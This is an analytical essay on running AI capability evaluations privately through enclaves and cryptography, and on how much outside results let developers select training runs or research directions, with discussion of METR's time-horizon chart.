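In the simplest approach, an intermediary that both sides trust receives the weights and the questions, runs the test and releases only the verdict. This adds almost no computation and works for any model that the intermediary has the hardware to run. But the intermediary could leak the weights, the questions or the score, and developers guard their weights closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unprotected weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

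A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, replaces the intermediary with a sealed area of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that even the machine's owner can't read. It signs reports with another key, which it derives from a secret the manufacturer burns into each processor.

As each layer of software loads, the system records its hash, and the processor signs a report containing all the hashes. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the code they approved. Each also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. They send the weights and questions only after these checks pass, through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.

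The hashes identify the code but don't show that it is safe, and developers often want to keep some of their code secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting a developer black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved mathematical functions, which can't send data out. Both sides must still trust the processor's manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude against them.

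Secure multi-party computation needs no special hardware. Each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares, and the parties calculate with the shares. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100. To share the number 7, the developer keeps 52 and sends the evaluator 55, which add up to 107 and wrap to 7. To share the number 5, the evaluator keeps 24 and sends 81. The developer then adds 52 and 81 to get 33 after wrapping, and the evaluator adds 55 and 24 to get 79. These two results add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5, although neither party has seen the other's number.

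Multiplication also works, but it requires the parties to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word. At the end, each party holds one share of the verdict. If both send their shares to the regulator, it can read the verdict, but the developer can't tell from its own share whether its model passed.

A zero-knowledge proof, another cryptographic method, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite a design for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing how it works. A developer could similarly prove that a set of answers came from the model it committed to, while keeping the weights secret. But the developer would have to run the test itself, so it would see the questions and could work out its score. Such a proof is more useful at the last step, when an intermediary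 that holds the score could prove to the regulator that the score is above the committed bar without disclosing it.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of using an intermediary, an enclave and multi-party computation to run a 5,153-item language test on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper.

| How the test runs | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test | Size of model | Whom the parties must trust |
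|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB | Anything the intermediary can host | The intermediary, with the weights, questions and score |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB | Published trials have used one graphics chip | The processor's manufacturer and the cloud company, not to collude |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB | 7 billion parameters in this comparison | The cryptography, and in the fastest versions each other to follow the procedure |

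At these speeds, the 400-question test would take about 21 seconds in an enclave and 82 minutes with multi-party computation. Either would be tolerable for an important verdict. But the timings come from samples of only 100 tokens, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering would take far longer. Multi-party computation also required both parties to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret.

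Enclaves are therefore the most practical choice for large models, but they also have limits. The graphics chip in the *Double Blind Evals* trial had 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips, and Trask and colleagues leave tests across many linked machines to future work.

### The output still informs whoever receives it

These methods all hide the inputs, but none makes the output less informative to its recipient. In the standard example of secure computation, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The poorer one still learns that the other has more money, because that is the question they agreed to answer.

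If the millionaires repeat the calculation 30 times and one of them enters a different invented balance each time, he can find the other's wealth to the nearest dollar, up to a billion dollars, even though each calculation is secure. To prevent this, they need a rule against changing their inputs and a limit on repetition, which the developer's commitment provides in the protocol above.

Encryption doesn't make the results less useful for selection either. A developer that receives scores or verdicts on ten runs from an enclave can choose among the runs as well as if the evaluator had emailed the results.

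Withholding the result from the developer requires a separate rule about who receives it. The rule is easy to enforce once the parties agree on it. PySyft, the software that ran the enclave trials described below, lets them choose before the test whether one or both of them will get the result. An evaluator that wants to withhold the result from the developer has to ask for that, and the developer can refuse to take part.

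The party that hosts the enclave may also learn something without receiving the output, because it can see how long the test ran. A model that stops quickly on hard problems might finish early. If the developer is the host, the evaluator could fix the running time in advance so that it doesn't depend on the score.

### Who learned the score in real trials?

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither side used real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions.

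The system hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from AISI. It didn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the calculation. Beers and Toner give a much looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.

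The result went only to the researcher who had started the evaluation. Trask and colleagues don't name the researcher's employer, but it was probably AISI, which supplied the evaluation code. If so, Anthropic didn't get the score from the system. Anthropic had little reason to want the score, since anyone could have run GPT-2 on the same public questions.

With TRUCE, the developer learns the score, because the platform posts the result on a public leaderboard after the model's owner and the dataset's owner agree to a test. Rajore and colleagues wanted to stop test questions from leaking into training data, so they had no reason to withhold scores. They expected models to improve faster if companies could run them on each other's private benchmarks. If they are right, secure computation could give developers more help with selection, because it would let them use tests that owners now keep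 private.

Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. In the trial, AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each used unpublished prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's were about harmful content in a local context. Both sets mostly test behaviour rather than capability, but the same set-up would also work for capability tests.

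The enclave apparently kept Google from calculating the score. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them, and the design sends the overall results to the evaluator. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

But the evaluators may have told Google the score afterwards. Trask and colleagues report no scores and don't mention whether Google received any. Google's announcement, Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), promises secrecy for the weights and the prompts but doesn't discuss who gets the result. "Double-blind" here means only that neither side sees the other's material, so an evaluation can be double-blind even if Google learns the score.

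The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so the evaluators could not rely on a rivalry between the cloud company and the model's owner to stop Google from seeing the answers. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and replacing it with open code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect everything.

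None of these trials released only a pass or a fail. The closest example in regular use may be AILuminate itself. MLCommons has published reports that grade 13 systems on its scale. The grades are coarser than scores, but they are public, so the developers can see them.

The components of a threshold-only test exist for a model that fits on one chip, but nobody appears to have deployed a system that sends the verdict to a regulator and withholds it from the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a collaboration to use PySyft, part of the underlying software, in AI evaluations. The aim is to protect both developers' models and other organisations' data.

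### What a regulator's response gives away

A regulator that receives the verdict will usually want to act on it. If a public rule requires extra safeguards for every model above the bar, the developer will learn the full one-bit verdict soon after the regulator does, because the regulator will demand safeguards only if the model passed.

A regulator with some discretion reveals less about the verdict. Suppose half of all models exceed the bar, and the regulator demands safeguards for 90% of those and, for unrelated reasons, for 10% of the rest. Its response then conveys 0.53 bits about the verdict instead of 1. But if a developer could put ten runs through this process, and the test made no errors, choosing a run by the regulator's response would gain it 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 if it chose by the verdicts themselves. Hiding nearly half of the information therefore removes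 only a fifth of the selection value.

The regulator would have to respond the same way to every verdict to reveal nothing, which would make the test useless for deciding how to respond. The test might still be useful for decisions the developer never observes, such as how urgently a government repairs its own computer systems. Limiting the test to one committed model does more to prevent selection, because the developer then learns nothing about its other runs from the regulator's response.

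Automatic enforcement would reveal the most to the developer. Petrie and colleagues propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that controls what the chip may do. The hardware would serve as a trusted intermediary between rival states. It could, for instance, confirm that a model has not exceeded a certain score while disclosing nothing else about the model. It could also require regular capability tests during training and halt training once a model crossed a threshold.

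The developer would almost certainly notice that its training had stopped. If the chip tested the model a hundred times during a run, the developer would know to within 1% of the run when the model reached the threshold. If the threshold were low enough for small experimental runs to reach, the developer could try ten training recipes and get an almost complete ranking of them from how soon each run stopped, even though each test releases only one bit.

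Such hardware would also have to withstand a developer with a state's resources. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of the twenty.

### How clinical trials handle the same problem

Medical researchers have long used intermediaries to keep interim results from a drug trial's sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of independent experts looks at the results for each treatment group and tells the sponsor little more than whether to continue, stop or change the trial.

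*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline adopted by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, says that the staff who run a trial should not know its interim results. If they knew that a drug seemed to be working, they might recruit different patients or judge outcomes differently.

If a trial has a published rule for stopping early, the sponsor can infer from a recommendation to continue that the results haven't met it. This is weak evidence when early stopping was unlikely anyway. If the sponsor expected a 10% chance of stopping, a recommendation to stop or continue conveys 0.47 bits on average, and it usually only confirms what the sponsor expected.

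A change to the trial can reveal much more. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that someone who knows both the rule for changing the number of patients and the number chosen may be able to calculate the interim effect. Suppose the rule makes the number of patients inversely proportional to the square of the interim effect. A sponsor that planned 400 patients for an effect of 10 percentage points, and is then told to recruit 625, can work out that the interim effect is 8 points. Allowing only a few possible trial sizes, or keeping the exact rule from the sponsor's staff, can reduce this leak.

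A committee's secrecy needs to last only until the trial ends, when the sponsor receives the full results. An AI evaluator would need to keep a score secret for as long as the developer could still use it to choose a recipe. It would also face the same problem with graded responses. If a regulator matched five levels of safeguards to the score, its demands could convey up to 2.3 bits per model, compared with at most 1 bit for a single pass/fail threshold.

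## What does an outside result tell a developer that it does not already know?

A developer that chooses among ten similar runs by their scores on the 400-question test gains 0.57 points over a random pick. But few developers would pick at random. Most AI companies test their own models, so an outside score improves their choice only if it adds to what they have already learned from those tests.

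### Counting what the developer already knows

Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, for someone who already knows a third. Let *A* be a model's true accuracy, *S* the outside score and *T* the result of the developer's own test. The outside score then adds

*I*(*A*; *S* | *T*) = *H*(*A* | *T*) − *H*(*A* | *S*, *T*).

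The first term is the developer's uncertainty after its own test, and the second is its remaining uncertainty after it also sees the outside score. If the outside score only repeats the developer's own result, the difference is zero.

A developer's existing knowledge can also make a result more informative. Suppose an evaluator publishes only how far a model scored above a named rival. A developer that has tested the rival can work out the model's level, while an outsider who knows nothing about the rival learns only the gap between the two.

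With ordinary scores, though, knowledge usually reduces what a result adds. Across the field's models, where true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an outsider with no other test learns about 2.0 bits from the 400-question score. Suppose the developer has already given its model 2,500 questions of the same kind, a test with a standard error of 1 point. That test conveys 3.3 bits and reduces the variance of the developer's uncertainty from 100 to 1/(1/100 + 1/1), or 0.99. The outside score, with an error variance of 6.25, then adds

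½ log₂(1 + 0.99/6.25) = 0.11 bits.

This matches the earlier figure for one developer's similar runs because the developer is again uncertain by only about 1 point before seeing the score.

The outside scores also do little to improve the developer's choice of run. If the developer gives its own test to all ten runs and chooses by the results, it gains 1.09 points over a random pick. The outside scores have a selection value of 0.57 points when used alone, but adding them to the developer's own results, with the best weighting, raises the gain by only 0.04 points, to 1.13.

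These figures assume that the only error in the developer's test is random. But some of its questions may have leaked into the training data and inflated the score by an unknown amount. If that adds an uncertainty of 5 points, an independent outside score provides about 1.0 bits of information about the model's accuracy. If the leak inflated all ten runs equally, though, their order would not change, and the outside scores would still improve the choice of run by only 0.04 points. A developer can therefore learn a lot about its model's accuracy from an outside result that barely helps it choose between runs.

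The calculation also assumes that both tests measure the same capability. In the next table, the developer's test instead measures a related capability, also with a spread of 10 points across the field. The table shows how much the outside score adds as the two capabilities become less closely related.

| Correlation between the two capabilities | What the outside score adds |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.11 bits |
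| 0.99 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.90 | 1.03 bits |
| 0.70 | 1.60 bits |
| 0 | 2.04 bits |

Even when a developer's own tests have a correlation of 0.9 with the outside test, the developer learns half as much from the outside result as an outsider who has no test. Developers therefore learn almost nothing only if their tests overlap almost completely with the outside one.

### How much do benchmark results overlap?

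Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Chance error in the scores lowers these correlations, but a wide range of models raises them. For instance, results on METR's time-horizon tasks run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Opus higher.

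A developer can predict an outside score better by combining several benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were best when they described each model with two numbers. The first tracked general capability, and scores on every benchmark rose with it. The second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research by AI agents.

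They then looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the others. The best five covered graduate-level science, very hard exam questions, competitive programming, academic knowledge and abstract puzzles. They could predict a model's other scores from these five with a median error of 3.9 points.

If prediction errors are roughly normal, a median error of 3.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which includes the 2.5-point chance error of the 400-question score. A developer that had run only those five benchmarks would therefore still learn about log₂(5.8/2.5), or 1.2 bits, from the outside score. That is much more than 0.11 bits and over half of what an outsider learns.

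This estimate is rough. Public scores come from different testing set-ups, which can move a result by more than 5 points, so a developer that ran every test the same way could probably predict better. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table of scores on which they measured the error. In a separate test on newly released models that used only data from before each release, predictions from five scores had a median error of 4.8 points.

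A developer can use predictions this coarse to see how its model compares with others, but not to choose between runs that differ by 1 point. To make that choice, it needs its own test of the skill.

### How many things do benchmarks measure?

Other analyses have found different numbers of factors, partly because they cover different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) needed two factors to explain 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 56 text-embedding tasks, and eight for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

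Even a dominant general factor can be a poor guide to which of several strong models will come first. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They predicted held-out answers better with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks than with a general factor alone. When they ranked the models by the general factor, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

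The general factor may be even less useful for comparing one developer's runs. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. Ten runs of the same size would then differ little on it and mostly differ in more specific skills, where benchmarks overlap less. High correlations across the field therefore don't guarantee that a developer's existing tests will rank its similar runs in the same order as an outside test.

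Some of those specific differences come from how developers prepare their models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. This reduced the advantage of models that had already been trained on similar questions. One factor explained 70% of the variance in scores when the models were tested as released, and 86% after the shared fine-tuning. Among Qwen models, the share rose from 74% to 93%.

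Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards. If unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, a developer is better placed than outsiders to predict a new score, because it knows what it trained the model to do.

Developers can also estimate some benchmark results from how well a model predicts ordinary text, which they already routinely measure during training. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of models on this measure before fine-tuning and on benchmark scores after it. The two orderings agreed for about 89% of pairs of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, but for only about 75% of pairs of instruction-trained models. Most products use instruction-trained models, for which the measure is a much weaker substitute for benchmark results.

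The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most of its benchmarks were multiple-choice. It also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Including them might have reduced the agreement. Outside evaluators usually test models as developers supply them, so the 70% figure is closer to their situation than the 86% figure.

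### Christiano's case for sharing results

A commenter replied to Charlie Steiner on LessWrong that AI companies are not short of benchmarks. In 2023, at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR, Paul Christiano made a longer case for sharing information about capabilities. He wanted evaluators to be free to publish their tasks, methods and results, along with descriptions of what AI agents did well and badly. He accepted that this might reveal some small improvements in agent design.

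Christiano argued that people who work with language models every day already have a detailed sense of what the models can do. Outsiders therefore learn much more from published results than developers do, and the people pushing hardest for progress are the least sensitive to those results. He also thought recent progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which had not required researchers to understand existing models' weaknesses in detail.

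He expected the benefits to be large. A developer that underestimates its model may take too few precautions, and governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

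In the running example, an outsider learns nearly 20 times as many bits as a developer with a good test of its own, which supports part of his reasoning. But this ratio doesn't measure how much risk either party's knowledge removes or adds, so it can't confirm his guess.

It also leaves out investors, who are outsiders too. Christiano expected results to speed up progress mainly by attracting interest and money, not by improving research. One reply to Steiner similarly argued that if a benchmark convinces sceptics in the technology industry that AI is important, they may also fund it. A developer could therefore benefit from a public score without learning anything new from it.

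Christiano answered that investment now uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding progress up by one day would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day of technical safety work would be worth at least twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. The trade breaks even if half a day is returned and is worth twice as much, but the whole day is lost if no time is returned. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much time is returned, which nobody has measured.

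Christiano also thought that language-model agents working in steps people can follow were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, so he worried less about results that helped developers improve them. In the comments, he predicted that training agents directly on the final outcome would add little to their performance. A commenter expected such training to be the fastest way to improve agents, and thought it would make them hard to check.

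Later events have supported the commenter more than Christiano. Epoch AI's index began growing faster when the first reasoning models appeared, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes developers investing heavily in specialised training environments of this kind. This investment also weakens Christiano's argument that agents were short of investment, which was his reason for expecting early work on them to slow later progress. But he was right that models would gain increasingly from writing out their reasoning and using tools.

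The case for sharing doesn't depend on Christiano's view of agents. His guess of 5 to 10 times left out any special benefit from drawing attention to agents, and the commenter who disagreed with him still thought sharing was good overall. Someone else worried that companies would compete for the best results, but proposed pooled reporting rather than secrecy as the remedy.

### What developers may measure badly

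A developer can have hundreds of benchmarks and still lack a good test of an important capability. Outside evaluators may specialise in tasks that take skilled people days, biology questions written by experts, or cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. If the developer's own tests have a correlation of only 0.7 with such a capability, the outside score in the running example adds 1.6 bits of information.

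There is weak evidence that agent tasks measure something different. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores found one general component that explained about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component if they were good at using computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. A developer that tested mainly mathematics would have missed this difference. However, the second component was only borderline significant.

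Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once, so scores rise together. Both explanations fit today's benchmarks. If a test measured a skill that no developer had worked on, a developer could predict most of the result from its existing scores in the deep world, but those scores would help very little in the contingent world, however well they predict one another.

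A test that adds a lot of information may still have a narrow use. Smola compares ways of choosing a few benchmarks to run on a new model. One way is to pick the benchmarks whose results are hardest to predict from those already chosen. This gives the most new information, but it tends to favour tests that resemble no others. Smola found that such tests were worse at predicting a model's remaining scores than tests that resembled many others. A developer might therefore learn a lot about one skill from an unusual outside test, but little about anything else. This would matter for selection only if the developer wanted more of that skill, and it may not want more skill with biological weapons.

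Developers' behaviour suggests they don't always have the tests they want. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath problems, and Microsoft's code-editing teams could not show that their many offline tests predicted what users did. A better outside test could have helped both companies.

An outside evaluator can also find something that a developer's own testing missed. OpenAI evidently learned something it could act on from the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, although the finding concerned the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities.

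Smaller developers learn more from an outside result because they can afford fewer tests of their own. Suppose one has only 100 questions, which give a standard error of 5 points. The 400-question outside score then adds about 1.0 bits of information about its model's accuracy, compared with 0.11 bits for the developer with 2,500 questions. When choosing among ten similar runs, the small developer gains 0.30 points using its own test alone and 0.63 points using the outside scores as well. This 0.33-point improvement is about eight times what the developer with 2,500 questions gets.

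The small developer gets this help only if it can have its own ten runs tested. Publishing the questions would allow that, and so would a service that scores any model submitted to it. The small developer could not use a published score for one leading company's model to decide which of its own runs to keep.

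## Do results help more by choosing runs or by choosing research directions?

An outside result can also help a developer decide what to work on next. For example, if a report shows that a leading company's model fails on long tasks, a small developer may spend the next year on that problem. Selection value doesn't include this benefit.

### One report and no runs to choose between

Suppose an evaluator publishes only the finding that current models usually fail at tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours. The finding includes no results for the developer's individual runs, and all of them probably share the weakness. The developer can't use the finding to choose between runs, so its selection value is zero.

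Now suppose the developer is about to commit a year of work to making its models either more accurate on short problems or more reliable on long tasks. The right choice would gain 10 points on the work the developer's customers care about, and the wrong one would gain 2. Before reading the report, the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that short problems are the right choice, so it would choose them and expect to gain 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6 points. If the report settles the question, the developer always chooses correctly and gains 10. The report therefore adds 2.4 points to the average gain, although it conveys only 0.88 bits.

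The scores of ten similar runs in the running example convey slightly more, about 1.1 bits, but choosing by them gains only 0.57 points. Counting bits misses the difference because the value of information depends on the decision it affects:

value of a report = average gain from the best choice after reading it − gain from the best choice without it.

Evidence too weak to change a developer's research plan can still help it choose between runs. Suppose the report is right only 65% of the time and favours long tasks. The developer's confidence in that programme rises from 30% to 44%, so it still prefers short problems. The report conveys about 0.06 bits but has no value for this decision, because the developer would have done the same without it. When runs are similar, the developer starts with little reason to prefer one, so a hundredth of a bit about each is enough to change which run it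 keeps.

The 8-point gap between the programmes is invented, so these figures don't prove that choosing directions matters more than choosing runs. With the same 70% starting belief, a fully reliable report is worth 0.3 times the gap, so it beats one round of run selection only if the gap exceeds about 1.9 points. A developer that completes six rounds a year could also gain up to 3.4 points from choosing runs, which is more than it would gain from the report.

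Most of those 3.4 points don't depend on an outside evaluator, though. A developer with its own 2,500-question test gains only 0.04 points a round from the outside scores, or about a quarter of a point a year. Likewise, the developer gains nothing from the report if its staff already knew that their models failed on long tasks, as Christiano would expect of people who use the models every day.

### What each channel needs

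| | Run selection | Research-direction guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must learn | Which of its own candidates is better | Which weakness deserves a programme of work |
| How many results it needs | Usually one for each candidate | One, which may be about another company's model, and sometimes none |
| How long the information stays useful | Until newer candidates replace the old ones, often a few months | As long as the weakness lasts, possibly years |
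| What blocks it | One submission per release, results only after deployment, or results that never reach the developer | Keeping the finding from the whole field, and sometimes the existence of the test as well |

The exact numbers in a report usually go out of date before the research directions it supports. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every seven months, a two-hour limit will be four hours by the end of that period, but a developer that had started to work on long tasks would still have good reason to continue.

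Several restrictions that stop run selection therefore do little to stop results from guiding research directions. If an evaluator tests only one model per company, no company can use the results to choose between runs, but a report that all the models failed the longest tasks could still redirect work at every company. Pooled reporting, which releases one figure for a group of models, has the same weakness, as does threshold-only reporting, since "every model failed" is a threshold result. Delaying results postpones the research they prompt but doesn't prevent it. A developer that never receives its own results can still get guidance from reading about a rival's.

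Withholding the details of failures probably has a larger effect. From a low score, a developer learns only that something is wrong, while a transcript may show that the model forgot an instruction or kept repeating a command that didn't work. Transcripts add little to the scores when a developer is choosing between runs, but they may be the most useful thing an evaluator can publish for someone deciding what to fix.

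Evaluation results can also lead developers to choose the wrong research direction. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice medical tests, where a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. A developer optimising for this score could end up with a model that is worse at helping doctors make decisions.

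### Steering before there is a result

A test can influence research before anyone takes it, because its tasks show what someone thinks is worth measuring. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, describes how this could happen with METR's time-horizon test. Many of the test's longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection whose public documentation includes a description and estimated duration for each task. The author counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths and noticed that many were cybersecurity contests. A company that wanted a better result could therefore train on such contests without seeing a score or a hidden question. The author thought companies probably chose what to train on for other reasons.

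Publishing the tasks themselves would help developers more directly. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, which requires tasks that a computer can grade, and a good automatic benchmark consists of such tasks. *Open-World Evaluations* notes that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, also serves as a platform for training. In a January note on the limits of its chart, METR (2026) concluded from this overlap that an evaluator who wants gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance would essentially have to make more realistic training settings than the AI companies do.

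Keeping the tasks secret removes this help, but developers can still prepare for the tasks they expect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will pick test tasks, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and posts a score. Because the score comes after the choice, the developer can't use it to select a run. The developer still responds to the test by choosing the model with the highest expected score, given its beliefs about which tasks might come up.

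If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. But if the evaluator draws one task at random from a private list, the developer has a reason to improve at every task it thinks might be on the list, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

Truong and colleagues want this to happen. They assume that the evaluator wants models to do well at everything that matters to society and that developers often know about more tasks than evaluators do. They prove that, under a random draw of one task, the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most

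4*B* × *d*,

where *B* is the largest difference that any two models can show on any task. The distance *d* compares the developer's expectations about the test with how much each task really matters. It is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The shortfall can't exceed *B* in any case, so the theorem guarantees something only when *d* is below a quarter.

A score based on one task is very noisy, but an evaluator who reveals more tasks teaches the developer what to expect next time. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs, the limit on the shortfall after *t* rounds of *k* tasks each is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 4 revealed in each round, the limit guarantees nothing after 33 rounds. Truong and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep looking for gaps in the test's coverage and change the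 test to fill them.

They also simulated the game using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They described its questions in terms of eight underlying skills and made a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only 90 of these, which used four of the skills. With a fixed public test, the simulated developer stayed well short of the best result for society, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. With a private random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to that result.

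This supports the idea that a hidden test can steer a developer, but it doesn't show that real companies behave this way. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another, and the test could change the direction of progress but not the total. A real company that spends a year on long tasks also gives up other work, so using results to choose research directions may raise the tested capability a great deal while adding much less to overall progress.

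In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger market that includes users and several companies, with language models acting as some of the participants. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The outcome depended on which skills the private questions rewarded, so secrecy didn't remove the evaluator's influence over what companies worked on.

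### The dispute over METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart shows the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR gives people and models tasks that take people from a few seconds to about ten hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, a figure that had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

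The chart would be a poor tool for choosing runs. According to METR's January note, the error on a model's horizon is about a factor of two in each direction. If that is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the test would correctly order two runs whose horizons differ by 10% only about 58% of the time. Two models released two years apart on the seven-month doubling trend would differ more than tenfold, and the test would almost always order them correctly.

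It looks more useful as research guidance. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rising horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A developer could read this as a list of things to work on, although it describes progress that developers had already made.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay published on 24 June 2026, argues that the time-horizon chart both predicts AI progress and helps cause it, and that it increases the risk from AI overall. The essayist, who had built one of the tasks in METR's collection, compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2000, Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, was calling his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The essay quotes him: "Companies recognize if they don't move that fast, they fall behind."

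This argument requires only that enough people come to treat the trend as the normal pace. It doesn't require companies to train on METR's tasks or even to aim for a longer horizon. The essayist believes that companies do aim for longer horizons and that this contributes to short-term progress, but gives no evidence for it.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered a similar worry in a separate discussion on LessWrong. The researcher thought that AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and were openly aiming for it. The researcher also thought that most of the public did not believe in it, so telling them what the companies thought would do more to reduce risk than to speed up progress.

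The researcher also described what they would expect to see if the chart's main effect were more investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting independently. Business customers would choose models by time horizon, and there would be leaked or public company plans to reach a 16-hour horizon by a particular quarter. The researcher had seen none of this.

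That is reasonable evidence that companies don't use the chart as a target. But the researcher was testing whether acceleration was the primary effect, and a smaller effect might leave no such signs. Customers and leaked plans also wouldn't reveal much about investors, who can act on the overall trend without caring which model is ahead.

The researcher accepted that Moore's law had probably sped up the chip industry by letting companies plan for the next generation of manufacturing, but thought it much harder to plan around time horizons. Nobody knows which change to a training recipe will turn a four-hour horizon into an eight-hour one. The comparison may work better for data centres and power supplies, which companies must order long before they know how good the next models will be.

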